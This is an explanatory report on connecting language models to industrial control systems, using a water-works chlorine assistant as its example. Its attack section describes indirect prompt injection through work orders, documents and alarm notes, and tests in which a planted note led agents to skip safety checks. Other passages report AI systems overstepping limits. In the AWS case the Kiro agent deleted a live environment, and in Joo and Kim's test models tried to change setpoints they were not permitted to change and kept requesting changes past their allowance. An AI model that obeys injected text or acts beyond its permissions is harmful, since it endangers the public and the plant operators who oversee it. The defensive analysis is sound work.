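Control engineers have long dealt with delays and lost messages between controllers and machines. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, matches the models' faults to these problems. The right-hand column applies them to the water works.

| Fault in the model or its service | Familiar control problem | At the water works |
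|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The new setpoint suits the water of 20 seconds ago |
| Failed or timed-out call | Dropout: a message is lost | The old setpoint stays in force |
| Number generated as text fragments | Quantisation: only certain values are possible | The model picks 0.5 or 0.6 when the water needs 0.55 |
| Plausible but false output | Disturbance: an outside push on the process | The model asks for 0.9 because of a reading that never existed |

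A dropout leaves the plant with old information, while a false output gives it wrong information that looks valid, so the two need different remedies. Du and Chan treat a false output as a disturbance of limited size and sketch when a control loop would remain stable despite it. They call the result "a design template, not a theorem".

Delay can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let *x* be the error, meaning how far the chlorine is above its target, and suppose a controller corrects the error in proportion to its size. If each correction uses a reading that is *T* seconds old, the error follows

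dx/dt = −K · x(t − T)

where *K* is the strength of the correction. With *K* = 0.1 per second, an error of 0.1 mg/L makes the chlorine change by 0.01 mg/L each second. Without any delay, the error shrinks by 63% every ten seconds and never overshoots.

The delay reaches its tolerable limit when the chlorine level swings up and down without the swings growing or fading. Such a swing can be written as x = cos(ωt), where ω sets its speed. The left side of the equation then becomes −ω sin(ωt), and the right side becomes −K cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides match if ωT = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and ω = K. The first condition means that the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Together the conditions give KT = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if KT is below this value and grow if it is above.

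With *K* = 0.1 per second, the limit on the delay is 15.7 seconds. A model call that takes 20 seconds gives *KT* = 2, so the loop is unstable. Suppose the chlorine has been steady at 0.6 mg/L with a target of 0.5. It reaches the target ten seconds after the corrections begin, but the controller is still responding to the old high reading, so the chlorine keeps falling to a low of 0.35 mg/L at 30 seconds. It then climbs to about 0.71 at 68 seconds. Although the sensor, pump and model are all working as designed, each swing is about 1.4 times the size of the one before, until the swings reach a limit or the safety system intervenes.

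Real software may tolerate less delay than the equation suggests, because the equation assumes that the correction changes continuously. Suppose the software takes a reading, waits *T* seconds for the model and then holds the answer until the next one arrives. That loop is stable only if *KT* is below 1, which reduces the limit from 15.7 seconds to 10.

Gentler corrections let a loop tolerate a longer delay, as *Control Theory Tutorial* shows for a similar system. At *K* = 0.01 per second, the chlorine loop in the equation could tolerate a delay of 157 seconds, but it would take ten times as long to correct an error. The model's role in the loop also matters. If it changes the setpoint only when an operator asks, the PLC still runs the fast loop and a 20-second wait is harmless. The delay becomes a problem when someone lets the model keep adjusting the setpoint in response to the latest readings.

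Quoted response times can leave out much of the delay. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, a single model call took about two to three seconds, which the example loop could easily tolerate. A full recovery, including data retrieval, simulation and retries, averaged 31 to 54 seconds, depending on the fault and the model. A loop with *K* = 0.1 that waited that long for each correction would be unstable. Vyas and colleagues consider their system fast enough for slow batch processes and for supervising other controllers, but not for equipment that needs a response within milliseconds.

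Robots tolerate much less delay than water pipes. According to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), touching and handling objects typically requires a new command at least every 33 milliseconds. If the model takes longer, the robot repeats old actions and its movement becomes jerky. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that repeating a command is risky because the command ignores new measurements, so the error grows until the next answer. Prediction can remove the problem if the process drifts at a known, constant rate, which it doesn't when a robot bumps into something.

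*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of how delay affects a physical robot controlled by a small neural network rather than a language model. The network normally took about 5 milliseconds to choose an action, the total delay from camera to movement was about 40 milliseconds, and the robot moved smoothly. When the researchers increased the network's time to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and performed much worse.

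A model can also delay equipment that it doesn't control. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated a processor shared by a language model and a motor controller that had to run at fixed intervals. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines when it could not interrupt the model's work. If an owner runs the chlorine assistant on the same computer as a control task to save money, the control task could miss deadlines too, even if the assistant's answers are all correct.

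Slow processes create a different timing problem. A good command takes a while to show its effect, so an operator who knows the plant waits before making another adjustment. In Joo and Kim's test chamber, the temperature takes about three hours to complete most of its response to a new setpoint, but the test software prompted the model to continue every ten minutes. In one run, the model kept requesting changes after it had used up its permitted total, until five refusals in a row ended the run. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) lists "premature feedback" among the typical failures in multi-stage recoveries.

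### Wrong labels, wrong units and false alarms

A PLC may store 0.5 mg/L as the whole number 50, at an address that an outsider can't interpret. To read the value correctly, the model needs a description of what it measures, its unit and its scale. If the model reads 50 as 50 mg/L, it will wrongly treat the concentration as dangerous.

Joo and Kim measured how much this information matters. They built nine tasks from their plant's records, each with a plausible misinterpretation, and gave them to four open-weight models. The models avoided the main misinterpretation in about 6% of trials when given only addresses and raw numbers, and in about 60% when given names, units and quality flags. Adding a written description of the plant, including known sensor faults and links between machines, raised this to 80%. The 80% figure is less certain than it looks because the gain came mainly from three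 tasks whose answers were in the description.

Names can also mislead, as in one task where the label on a humidity reading suggested the wrong location. The chamber also has a dew-point sensor that staff ignore because they know it reads too high. A model that trusted this sensor would reason well from a wrong reading. A check of data types or permitted ranges would not catch either problem.

In another of the tasks, the models had to explain why the plant's drying unit had stopped twice outside its schedule. The unit's own automatic controls had caused both stops, though they looked like faults. The largest model, GLM-5.2, avoided wrongly reporting a fault in three of five attempts when it had only names and units, and in four of five with the written description. The plant has also had the reverse problem, when a status flag showed normal operation while the drying unit ran an abnormal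 cycle.

Safety filters can also raise false alarms. Taukoor and colleagues tested two models designed to flag harmful text. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had classed as harmless under normal conditions. Llama-Guard 3 flagged only two of them but missed all 28 commands whose danger depended on an interlock. Neither filter had access to the machine's state, so neither could have judged the commands properly.

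If a false alarm at the water works leads the assistant or an operator to stop dosing, untreated water enters the pipes. A plant that must keep running has no response that is safe in every situation, so "when in doubt, deny" is a weaker rule there than it is for a chatbot.

### When the plant changes and the model does not

Pumps wear out, pipes clog and staff replace sensors. As the plant changes, a model that suited it when installed can become wrong without any change to the software, a problem engineers call drift.

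Vyas and colleagues simulated an example in the reactor, where deposits gradually reduced the cooling system's ability to remove heat. The ordinary controller correctly opened the cooling valve further, but the valve reached its limit and the temperature kept rising past the safety threshold. The successful response was to feed in less material and accept lower production. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in eight of ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in nine. Both models had help from monitoring software that had already identified the fault and a simulator that could represent it. Vyas and colleagues note that a simulator cannot test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled.

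Simulators can also be wrong about normal conditions. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that works perfectly in simulation but misjudges its grip on the factory floor. An accurate simulator can become inaccurate over time if nobody updates it when the plant changes.

Staff usually know about such changes and record them, but the model may not read the records. Joo and Kim's plant keeps a journal of incidents and repairs, and the models had a tool to search it, but they used it in only four of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never used it. When the researchers removed two lessons from the description that every model received, leaving them only in the journal, average scores fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on one incident and from 1.02 to 0.86 on the other. (Bonus points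 allowed scores slightly above 1.) Putting the journal entry into the prompt restored the scores, but this requires someone to know in advance which entry matters, and the plant's journal and documents already total about 1.5 million characters.

The model can also change, for instance if its supplier replaces it with a new version. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that helps engineers find hazards. The identified hazards included unlogged model calls, instructions that changed between runs and results attributed to the wrong model version. At the water works, a missing version record would make it hard to tell whether an unusual dose came from a change in the water, a worn pump or a new model.

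### Two automatic systems on one process

Many plants already have several automatic systems that affect the same equipment. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on one process without communicating, each can make wrong assumptions about what the other will do.

The delay equation shows how two sound controllers can fail together. Suppose the water works has two programs that correct the chlorine level, each with *K* = 0.05 per second and a delay of 20 seconds. For each program alone, KT is 1, which is below the limit of 1.57, so the chlorine swings die out. An engineer who tested either one alone would approve it. When both run, they respond to the same error and their corrections add up. The combined *K* is 0.1 per second, KT is 2, and the swings grow as they did with the single faster controller. This result comes from the mathematics, not from a test on a plant, but it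 is a good reason not to approve a new controller based on tests in which the others were switched off.

Automatic systems can also stop each other from working without any oscillation. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft battery malfunctions in 2013. The aircraft had a system meant to open valves and remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke had no effective way out.

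Joo and Kim's live tests show how readily a language model tries to adjust neighbouring systems. Each run allowed the model to change one setpoint, but the model was not told which. Of the 61 commands that reached the plant's safety checks, 11 tried to change the chilled-water temperature instead of the permitted setpoint. These commands followed the plant's documentation, which recommends adjusting the chilled-water and supply-air temperatures together. The checks refused all 11. Without them, a model asked to warm one room could have changed the water temperature for the whole cooling system.

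## How does the connection expose a plant to attackers?

The models in Joo and Kim's test issued the 11 chilled-water commands because they were following a recommendation in the plant's own documentation, which no attacker had altered. But a model may also follow text that an attacker has written, so someone who can change a document, a work order or an alarm comment may be able to influence the equipment without logging in to the control system.

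### Instructions and data arrive as the same text

A PLC keeps its program separate from its readings. A chlorine reading of 0.2 can change which step the program takes next, but it can't add a line to the program. A language model instead receives the operator's request, its standing instructions and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text fragments. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes separating data from instructions in such a sequence as an unresolved problem.

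Attackers can exploit the connection through prompt injection. In the direct form, an attacker types a malicious instruction into the model's ordinary interface. In the indirect form, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes, the attacker places the instruction in outside content that the model reads while doing a legitimate job for someone else. The instruction then influences the model even though its source has no authority to direct it.

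The indirect form matters more in a plant, because few strangers can type into a control-room assistant but many people can write something it will read. Rafy lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm annotations as possible routes. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) adds printed notices and labels, which some robots can read through a camera.

The water works' assistant could not tell a real chlorine shortage from a sensor in calibration fluid because it was not connected to the work orders. Connecting it would help with that problem, but would also let anyone who can file a work order, including an outside contractor, send text to a model that can change the chlorine setpoint.

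Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that leads an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The command has the correct format, but it could overload other lines or cut off part of the grid. To compare defences, Rafy simulated 500 commands from an agent under attack, 421 of them unsafe. A format check stopped none of the unsafe commands, and a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. A random generator produced the commands, so the test shows what the defences miss but not how often injections succeed against a real model.

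### Tests in a simulated control room and on a simulated grid

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studied hostile text in security logs, found that production models now largely resist crude, direct injections. Models are less resistant to persistent or plausible messages.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five language-model agents, each with a different role, running a simulated nuclear control room. An attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing for instance as a regulator, a manager or a vendor. The attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of its six critical safety functions. Four leading models faced the same 149 recorded sessions, and the attack succeeded in 8.7% to 12.1% of them, depending on the model.

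No session defeated all four models, but a third of the sessions defeated at least one. The models had similar scores but different weaknesses, so an owner who replaced one with another would mostly change which attacks succeed. Some guardrails that reduced successful attacks on one model increased them on another. The percentages don't apply to a real control room, because the plant was a simplified text simulation and a rule-based program stood in for the person who approves major actions. An attacker who tailored the messages to each model might also have succeeded more often.

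*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a University of Arkansas study, tested the effect of a single note on AI agents. The agents had to decide whether solar installations on a simulated local grid could export more power without exceeding the voltage limit. An attacker had falsified the data from the solar equipment so that unsafe requests looked safe, but the agents could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 consulted the meters in at least 89% of cases, and none of their decisions under this attack broke the voltage limit.

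Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar equipment, stating that verification was not required. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku approved two without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places. Opus approved none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model's habit of checking is not a safeguard if a sentence in a data field can stop the model from checking. A separate check that the models could not skip blocked all three approvals.

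Such a check needs an independent source of data. Xia tested a conventional check that simulated each request using the same falsified solar data, and it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A check that also used the meters approved only 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. Getting meter readings on demand also takes minutes. At the water works, a program that checked the assistant's setpoints against the same chlorine sensor would be as vulnerable to false readings as the assistant. A second analyser on a separate connection would give the program an independent reading to compare with the sensor's.

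### The model uses someone else's permissions

The OPC UA server's permission check protects the plant only if the model uses a suitably restricted account. If an integrator connects the chlorine assistant through an engineer's account, the server will accept from the assistant anything it would accept from the engineer. A night-shift operator who is normally allowed to change only one setpoint could then change others by asking the assistant, and so could the writer of a malicious work order.

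The connectors in *IndustriConnect* (2026), which link AI assistants to industrial equipment, have this weakness. Every tool call runs with the connector program's full privileges, whoever requested it. An on/off setting can disable writes, but the connectors do not check individual users' permissions or keep a tamper-evident log. Their developers warn that injected text could trigger unintended writes. They recommend permissions for each tool, logs of every write, secure connections and human approval of safety-critical changes for production use.

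### A path into a closed network

If the model runs in the cloud, the plant has to send its readings off site and receive the model's commands from outside. CISA warns that this can create attack paths from the internet, and that owners may not know about every outside connection a vendor's product makes.

The plant's security also depends on its supplier's security. According to the security training organisation SANS, attackers increasingly target engineering firms, integrators and vendors because compromising one can give leverage over dozens of infrastructure owners. An integrator with permanent access to the chlorine assistants of 30 towns would be a more attractive target than any single town.

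The variable names, units and plant descriptions that help a model interpret readings can also help an intruder, who would otherwise have to work out much of this information. CISA identifies network diagrams, logic diagrams and operating sequences as highly valuable to attackers, and they stay valuable because plants change slowly. CISA also warns that a model trained on process readings may retain those readings for longer than the owner intended.

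### Closing the path, and what it costs

CISA's preferred design pushes data out of the control network. A program inside the plant copies selected readings to a buffer outside, and the model reads the buffer. Some sites enforce the direction with a data diode, a device that can physically transmit only one way. An attacker who takes over the cloud service can then read the exported data but cannot use the link to reach a PLC.

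The main drawback of a one-way link is that the chlorine assistant could no longer write its setpoint. The operator would have to read its suggestion and enter the number by hand. The assistant also couldn't ask for a reading that nobody had chosen to export, and its data would be as old as the last transfer. These limits hardly matter for a maintenance forecast, but they rule out automatic control. A one-way link also doesn't remove false information from the data it carries, so a false alarm comment would travel out with the readings and could still distort the advice that the operator acts on.

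Some products need inbound access, for instance for updates. CISA advises against persistent inbound access and wants any remote connection to pass through the site's existing, approved gateway. Staff can open the connection for one job and close it afterwards, but a supplier then can't repair an urgent fault until somebody at the plant is available to open it. Running the model on site avoids the cloud link, but the owner has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model. In the test by Hofmann and colleagues, the local models made more mistakes.

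The model should also have its own account. CISA recommends logging the model's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the model or an operator changed a setpoint, and staff could disable the model's access without locking anyone else out. Many older controllers don't distinguish between users, so the integrator may have to keep this log in the software that provides the model's tools.

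That account needs very few permissions. The chlorine assistant has to read a few values and write one, within limits on range and speed that other software enforces. For agents that manage computer networks, *NetInjectBench* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk diagnostic tools open and checking high-impact actions against trusted change records and maintenance windows. If a record is missing, the agent should gather more information or open a ticket. This can delay urgent work, such as responding to a storm that sends dirty water into the plant, because nobody will have filed a change record beforehand. The records also have to come from a system that the attacker can't edit.

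Finally, owners can test the assistant with hostile input by placing false instructions in copies of work orders and manuals and recording what the assistant tries to do. They need a simulator or test bench for this, because a successful test attack on the live plant would be a real incident. Results in *NRT-Bench* varied widely between models, so owners would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or its guardrails.

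### Why defenders have less time

Obscurity has given industrial systems some protection, because an intruder who reaches a PLC still has to learn what it controls and how the process responds. The title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) suggests that the need for this knowledge has been a barrier in itself.

Tests in autumn 2026 indicate that AI agents can break into industrial control networks quickly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and went from the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of ten models tested by the security company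 Frenos produced successful attack plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36%. Both companies sell security services, and Frenos gave the models information about their targets and tested only the planning.

Human approval can take longer than an automated attack. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research Booz Allen did for one of its own products, in which a conventional security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an approved response, but the automated attacker had taken over the network domain in six. Plants can't make up the difference simply by patching faster. Sabin notes that many are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading equipment can interrupt essential services. Hurried patches can also cause outages.

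Attacks have also occurred outside laboratories. Help Net Security reports that US agencies are tracking a group that has targeted PLCs in water and energy systems since at least March 2026 without needing a software flaw. The agencies believe the group is linked to Iran. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* refers to an AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility.

AI can also speed up defence. The US national laboratory PNNL (2026) used its ALOHA software to strengthen a simulated water treatment plant against an attack of more than 100 steps. The work took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would typically take weeks. This helps a plant prepare, but somebody still has to decide how to respond to each alert.

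### When the defence restarts the process

Letting software make that decision can save time. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to make it, using reinforcement learning and no language model. The agent defends an emulated network of three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, it receives six counts of the data packets crossing different parts of the network and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one supervisory computer, one tank process, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its credentials and network address, which can interrupt operations.

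The agent learns to keep a total cost low. Resetting a tank process costs 3 points, and a tank that an intruder has corrupted costs 10 points for every period it stays that way. Le and Stadler compared the agent with a simple rule that shows what these numbers imply. If *p* is the estimated probability that an intruder has corrupted the tank, the rule resets it when the expected cost of the corruption exceeds the cost of the reset:

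10p > 3, or p > 0.3

If the estimates are accurate, about seven in ten resets made just above that threshold would interrupt a healthy process. The trained agent also considers later periods, so its threshold may differ, but it learned from the same costs.

At the water works, a needless reset could stop the dosing and let untreated water into the pipes. If the owner therefore set the penalty for a reset at 9 points, the rule's threshold would rise to 0.9. At 10 points or more, the rule would never reset the process. Choosing the penalty is a safety decision, even if it looks like a setting in a security product. Le and Stadler's model does not yet include operational safety, but they plan to add it.

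Even a low false-alarm rate can also cause many needless restarts. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly restarted the process in one of every 1,000 30-second periods without an intrusion, it would do so almost three times a day, or about 1,050 times a year. If there were one real intrusion a year, nearly every restart would be a mistake. This is why CISA tells owners to compare false positives with how often real events occur. An attacker who learned what triggers a restart could use the agent to stop the dosing without reaching the PLC.

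Le and Stadler's results don't show how often this would happen. Their best agent performed almost as well as one with full information about the system, but every evaluation run contained an attacker, and the score combined the damage and the resets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, also points out that the agent's estimates relied on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real plant would not have in advance.

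An owner could let the agent reset supervisory computers but not the process, since a PLC can keep dosing while those computers restart. But the operator could not see the process during the restart, possibly in the middle of an attack. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the same idea, which is to display the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. The operator could then check whether the plant can tolerate a restart before ordering one, but this would bring back some of the delay that the agent was meant to remove.

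## What has gone wrong in running systems so far?

Most of the failures described above happened on test benches or in simulations. Failures in running systems are harder to study because the company involved usually holds most of the evidence. Driverless cars in the United States are a partial exception, since their makers report safety defects to a federal regulator and bystanders film failures. Two of the cases below involve cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's software is an AI system that controls heavy equipment near people, though it was built specifically for driving and is not a chatbot.

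### A power cut and a queue for human help

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a power cut that began at a PG&E substation left much of San Francisco without electricity. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out at major intersections.

Waymo designed its software to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers are supposed to. But a car can also send a "confirmation check" asking Waymo's fleet response team to confirm that it is doing the right thing. On the evening of the San Francisco blackout, many cars sent these requests at about the same time, according to *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*. The team fell behind, and cars stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing while they waited.

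Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Hardly any car waits at 10 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These figures are illustrative, but any support team's backlog grows when requests arrive faster than its staff can answer them.

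The assumption that cars would need help at different times failed when the power cut gave a large part of the fleet the same problem at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Some cars may therefore have had trouble reaching the team at all, though Waymo's own explanation was the backlog of requests for help.

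Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may have to free cars in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

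Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully on the day of the blackout, but that figure doesn't show how many cars got stuck or for how long. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that the stalled cars blocked arterial roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

Waymo responded with a software update to help the cars pass dark traffic signals "more decisively". If the cars request human help less often, the queue will be shorter, but people will have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The update targets power cuts, and an earthquake or flood could cause a similar rush of requests for other reasons.

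Waterworks could have the same problem. If one integrator supports the chlorine assistants of 30 towns, its staff may easily handle the occasional difficult case. But a regional storm that sends dirty water into all 30 plants would cause them to request help at the same time, just when a late answer does the most harm.

### Freeway closures and a fix that did not hold

In 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and drove into places where they should have stopped or stayed out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the events up to June. Press reports and a second set of recall documents cover the rest.

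| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June |
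| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated the software on the 3,871 recalled cars and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 6 November | A car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |
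| 19 November | | Waymo filed two new recalls |

In a 19 May post quoted by SFist (2026), a passenger described a car that "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it. This is a single account, but Waymo confirmed in its filing that cars entered active work zones in the area and that the defect could make them drive there "at speed".

In the filing, Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults need different repairs. A car that detects the cones correctly can still drive between them and end up among construction workers if its software gives higher priority to avoiding another hazard, and better recognition would not prevent that.

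The June update addressed both causes by improving recognition of work zones, giving them higher priority and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

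The incidents resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the police, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

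Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from them (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also cites a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have. The DMV's objection was that the same kind of error had returned after a fix, which neither point addresses. The filing lists 13 entries into work zones before the June update, and the later recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents after it. We can't tell from these counts whether the update reduced the rate without knowing how many freeway miles were driven in each period, but the remaining problem was serious enough for another recall.

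The new freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is crude but probably more dependable, because it does not rely on the software detecting a closed lane.

The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. The software apparently did not keep to the officer's last instruction. Control engineers would recognise this as a lost signal, and designers have to decide in advance whether the last command still applies when a signal is lost. Waymo finished updating the cars for this problem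 on 6 November, before filing the recall.

Claims Journal also reports a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had sent out a software fix in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after that. As with the read-back at the water works, a completed update shows only that the cars received the software. It may take months of driving to learn whether they behave differently.

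After the power cut, Waymo wanted its cars to hesitate less, but on the freeway it needed them to be more cautious. Although the June recall filing does not link the freeway incidents to the earlier change, an owner who adjusts a system after one incident should retest it for the opposite kind of mistake.

### An AWS coding agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let a coding agent called Kiro change a running system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter.

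Amazon disputes much of this. It says the disruption was "extremely limited" and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It says the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI.

Despite their differences, Amazon and its employees both describe an agent with more access than it should have had. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave the tools the same permissions as that user. They also said that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which would normally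 have been necessary.

Amazon and Gizmodo differ on whether the decision by Kiro, the AI agent, counts as a cause of the outage. Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", because any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. The outage required both Kiro's decision to delete the environment and permissions broad enough to allow it. One incident can't show whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to choose deletion, so Amazon's claim of coincidence remains unproven.

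Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This fits Amazon's explanation, but it also restores the second approval that employees said was missing. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Employees linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so it may be denying that the incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

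The unavailable spending report put nobody in physical danger, but the industrial connectors described earlier have the same weakness. If an integrator gave the chlorine assistant an engineer's account, "delete and recreate" could mean wiping the dosing program from a PLC and loading a new one. Rebuilding a web service takes it offline for some hours, but water would keep flowing through the pipes without chlorine while the dosing was off.

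### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several failures hit large organisations within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations that companies and officials gave.

| Date in November | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft 365, including email | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began deploying over the summer |
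| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 | An internal National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified information | Security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

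The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert in October urged organisations to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. A repair caused the outage, and no AI system controlled the network or gave it a faulty command.

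*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that people at Wall Street firms and the NSA told Congress that updates meant to stop future AI-assisted attacks had triggered the outages. A congressional official described organisations pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle. The headline goes much further than this evidence, but the article does support the indirect link and extends it to the banks on the word of unnamed sources. JPMorgan publicly cited only a software bug.

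Microsoft's outage fits the account less well. The company said "AI / agents" did not cause the outage. The defective fix dates from the summer, so the October alert cannot have prompted it, and Microsoft did not say what the fix was for. The FAA blamed a network malfunction and did not mention AI. The government and most of the affected companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

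The indirect link still matters to infrastructure owners because a plant with no AI at all can suffer an outage when someone else's AI finds a flaw in its software and its staff have to patch it in a hurry. The number of such flaws is also growing. On the day the NSA's network went down, US authorities urged organisations to install an update for Java, another widely used programming language, after a security startup used AI to help find a bug in it.

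If the reports are right, the Microsoft outage contributed to injuries at a hotel pool at Phantasialand, a theme park near Cologne. On 13 November, a fault in an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool. According to Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage*, the pool's safety system detected the problem and emailed a warning, but staff never received it. Fifteen guests were hurt, and four went to hospital. The reports mention no AI in the dosing system.

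Ernicke's *Outlook-Störung* makes clear that the connection to Microsoft comes from the park's operator. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the outage to 11 November, and Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, says it lasted about 24 hours. If both were right, email would have been working again before the pool alarm. Ernicke dates the outage to 13 November, which would remove the conflict.

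Whatever happened to the email, an alarm that depends on an office service and on someone reading it is a weak last defence. The safety system at the water works closes the dosing line itself, without a network or anyone reading a message. The hotel case also shows how easily a search for "AI incidents" could include cases that did not involve AI or miss cases that did. Someone might link this case to AI because of the overdose, the tech company and the November date, although nobody has reported such a link. If a language model's setpoint had caused the same overdose, the news might have called it a "technical fault".

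### What the public record can miss

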